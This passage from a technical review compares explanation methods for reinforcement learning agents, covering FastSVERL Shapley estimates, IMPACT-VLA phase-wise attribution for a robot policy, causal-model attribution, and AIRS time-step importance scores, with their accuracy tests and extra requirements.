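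*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* introduces FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the scores for all states at once. It has two main models:

- The characteristic model estimates g(S). To explain behaviour, it receives an observation in which an impossible value marks each hidden feature, and it tries to predict the original policy's action probabilities. Observations that differ only in their hidden features look identical to it, so its best prediction is their average, which is exactly what g(S) should be.
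- The Shapley model receives the full observation and outputs one score φᵢ per feature. Training draws random sets S and penalises the squared difference between g(S) − g(∅) and the sum of the scores of the features in S. Drawing sets of different sizes with the right frequencies makes the Shapley values the best solution. A final correction divides any remaining gap equally among the features, so the scores satisfy completeness.

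Attributing outcomes takes a further step, because g(S) is now a return. FastSVERL trains one value network that takes the current state, the state to explain and the set of known features as inputs, instead of solving a separate learning problem for every combination of state and feature set.

The study measured accuracy on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough for exact calculation. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 (a typical error of less than 0.1) for the behaviour estimates, the return estimates and the final outcome scores. Errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate.

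For behaviour explanations, the researchers could avoid some of this error by dropping the characteristic model and instead drawing one random state that matched the known features for each training example. This halved the training time, and the scores were as accurate as those based on exact values of g(S).

They also trained behaviour explanations for much larger versions of Mastermind, with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training settled after roughly 0.7 to 1.3 million updates per model. The method can therefore run at that scale, but nobody can compute the exact values needed to check whether its scores are right. A low training error for the Shapley model shows only that it matches the characteristic model.

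Another difficulty is that an analyst may have only old recordings, made while the agent was still learning. FastSVERL then uses importance sampling, which multiplies each recorded example's training error by

π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

where π is the policy to explain and π_old is the policy that chose the recorded action a in state s. In Mastermind, this reduced the error compared with using the recordings unweighted, but fresh data from the final policy gave better results. One likely reason is that the weight averages 1 over the actions the old policy could have taken in a state. It therefore does little to correct for old policies visiting different states.

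FastSVERL can also update its explanations while the agent trains. In a test on explanations of predicted returns, the explanation models received 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates for every update to the agent. With 1 or 2, the error rose sharply when the agent's play suddenly improved. With 10 or 50, it stayed fairly low throughout. Someone monitoring a training run would therefore need to use much more computation on explanations when the policy is changing fastest.

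### Rerunning a robot with parts of its input replaced

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, attribute a robot's success to its inputs in different phases of a task. They study OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's readings of its own position into motor commands. It produces eight actions each time it reads its inputs. The method works as follows:

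1. Record one successful run and split it into phases wherever the robot's actions change markedly. Move each boundary to the nearest moment at which the policy reads new inputs.
2. Treat each combination of a phase and an input type as one player. The input types are a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the robot's position readings and the instruction.
3. Apply Shapley-value sampling with 128 orders, but rerun the whole task from the same starting point after adding each player and record whether it succeeds. Replacement inputs stand in for the players not yet added.

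The reruns use live readings from the robot's cameras and sensors rather than the original recording. If a missing image early in the task causes the robot to miss a bowl, later images show the bowl where it actually is. The scores therefore include the consequences of earlier mistakes and the robot's attempts to correct them.

Half of the 30 tasks had five phases, which gives 20 players. Evaluating the 128 orders takes 2,688 runs, compared with about a million for an exact calculation.

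Kim and Park checked the sampling on three artificial games small enough to calculate exact scores. In the first, players' effects simply added up. The second had delayed credit, with dependencies between players at different times, and the third had explicit interactions between phases. With 128 orders, the mean absolute error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the exact scores was above 0.89 in all three games. This is good evidence that 128 orders are enough, but it doesn't test whether the phases and replacements make sense for a robot.

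The most important input type changed from one phase to the next in 25 of the 30 simulated tasks. In one group of tasks, the instruction mattered most early, and the wrist camera and position readings became more important later. A single score per input for the whole episode would hide these changes.

Two further tests compared ways of ranking the players. The deletion test replaces the top one to five players and measures the loss of success, and the insertion test keeps only those players and measures how much success remains. Higher is better in both:

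| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all phases | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Replacing one player at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Shapley values over all phases clearly beat the immediate change in the action in both tests. But they had no clear advantage over replacing one player at a time in the deletion test, or over Shapley values within each phase in either test. Much of the benefit in the deletion test may therefore come from measuring success instead of the next action. The Shapley method also has an advantage over a method based on actions because both tests measure success under the same replacements that the Shapley method uses.

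The reruns also show that later inputs can compensate for the loss of earlier ones. For pairs of players that partly duplicated each other, the later one raised the success rate by 0.025 when the earlier one was present and by 0.082 when it was missing. Some of this difference comes from selection, because the researchers chose pairs whose later member helped more when the earlier one was absent. When they retested the strongest pairs under new conditions, the effect remained on average but was less consistent.

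In 62.5% of the redundant cases examined for recovery, later information helped the robot succeed without bringing it back to its original path. A fidelity test that checks whether actions match the original ones would count these cases as failures, even though the robot completed the task.

The choice of replacement affected the size of the scores more than their order. Kim and Park replaced camera images with an average image, uniform grey, a blurred copy or random noise. Rank correlations between the four sets of scores were 0.73 to 0.82, and the three highest-ranked players overlapped by 86–93%. These figures probably overstate how robust the rankings are, because Kim and Park seem to have used the same average position and empty instruction to replace the other inputs in all four cases.

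### Following an input's effect through a causal model

Researchers cannot rerun a task if they only have past recordings, such as those of a season's irrigation. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal model instead. An analyst supplies a graph showing which variables influence which others, and the program learns the strength and form of each influence from recorded episodes. It then changes one feature slightly, calculates how the other variables change as a result, and divides the change in the action by the change in the feature.

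In Wang and colleagues' irrigation example, humidity affects how much water the policy uses both directly and through the crop's weight. Ordinary perturbation keeps the weight fixed, so it misses the second effect. They also link copies of the graph across successive time steps to estimate how an earlier observation or action affects a later action. In a simplified Blackjack game, earlier actions influenced the final decision less than recent ones did, but the player's hand had about the same influence however early it was changed.

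A small change to a feature often leaves a discrete action the same, so the feature scores zero. In Blackjack, the player's hand scored zero at most steps, even though it is crucial to the decision. Measuring the change in the Q-value avoids these zeros but can credit features that don't affect the choice, such as crop pests, which reduce the harvest without changing how much water the policy uses. Wang and colleagues recommend the action-based score by default and the Q-value score as a supplement.

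A causal score can also credit a feature that the network ignores. In another example, a car's policy uses only the distance to its destination, but the distance from the start gets an equally high score because the graph treats it as a cause of the remaining distance. The score describes the assumed physical system rather than the network's computation, and if the graph is wrong, it may not describe the real system either. The approach is also hard to apply to images, where an analyst would need a graph of how a large number of pixels influence one another.

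### Scoring time steps instead of features

Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS*, look for the steps in an episode that did most to determine its final reward. They train a recurrent network on many recorded episodes to predict that reward as

predicted reward = Σ_t θ(h_t) × u(h_t) + b

where h_t summarises the episode up to step t, and θ and u are learned functions. The importance of step t is the absolute value of θ(h_t), after a filter removes steps at which the agent's state has little correlation with the final reward. The method doesn't need access to the policy's weights or Q-values. However, the score leaves out u(h_t), so a step can rank highly even if it adds almost nothing to the prediction.

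Yu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the agent's actions at the selected steps with random ones. They divided the resulting change in reward by the change from doing the same at randomly chosen steps, so a ratio above 1 is better than chance. The tasks were driving, altering malware to evade detection, moving through two computer networks as an attacker, and a form of dishonest cryptocurrency mining. AIRS had the best average result in every task, though its lead was small in one of the two networks.

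The alternatives to AIRS included plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, applied to a network that predicts the reward. They did much worse in driving, where episodes are long. Yu and colleagues suggest that gradients vanish over long sequences, as other researchers found with hospital records.

AIRS also helped the researchers find two errors in the reward function of CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks on computer networks, and Microsoft's team acknowledged them. AIRS is therefore useful for debugging, but its scores show only when something important happened, so an engineer still has to find out which input led to the action at that step.

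### Extra requirements and precise timing

All of these methods need more than the trained policy and a single observation:

| Method | What it attributes | Additional requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SVERL outcome scores | Expected return, to features in one state | How often the agent visits each state, and a simulator or model to evaluate altered policies |
| FastSVERL | The same | Many recorded steps or a simulator, and several trained networks |
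| IMPACT-VLA | Success, to input types in each phase | A simulator that can restart from the same point, and thousands of runs per task |
| Causal model | An action, to current and earlier features and actions | A causal graph and recorded episodes |
| AIRS | Final reward, to time steps | Many recorded episodes with their final rewards |

None of these methods seems to have been tested on whether it can explain precise timing. The closest example is Wang and colleagues' car, which accelerates and must then brake at a critical distance to stop at its destination. The distance scores were non-zero only between steps 303 and 322, around the switch to braking. This identifies the right moment, but perturbing the remaining distance would too, because the policy depends on nothing else. Wang and colleagues didn't measure what would happen if the car braked a few steps late.

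The other experiments are too coarse for this purpose. IMPACT-VLA cannot separate inputs within a group of eight actions. It also keeps the phase boundaries at fixed times, so if a replacement delays the robot, the "grasping" phase may include part of its approach. For driving, AIRS selects a stretch covering 5% of the episode, which would be 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode.

SVERL's outcome scores look better suited to timing because they measure the effect of hiding information at one moment and then restoring it. Suppose a bird needs to flap now to earn its remaining 10 points, and will crash if it waits. If it flaps in one frame out of 11 on average, it can expect only 0.9 points when the current frame's features are all hidden, so those features share a score of 9.1. If it could safely flap one frame later, it would earn all 10 points either way, and every feature would score zero.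 The network's output could be the same in both situations, and attributing that output would then not distinguish them.
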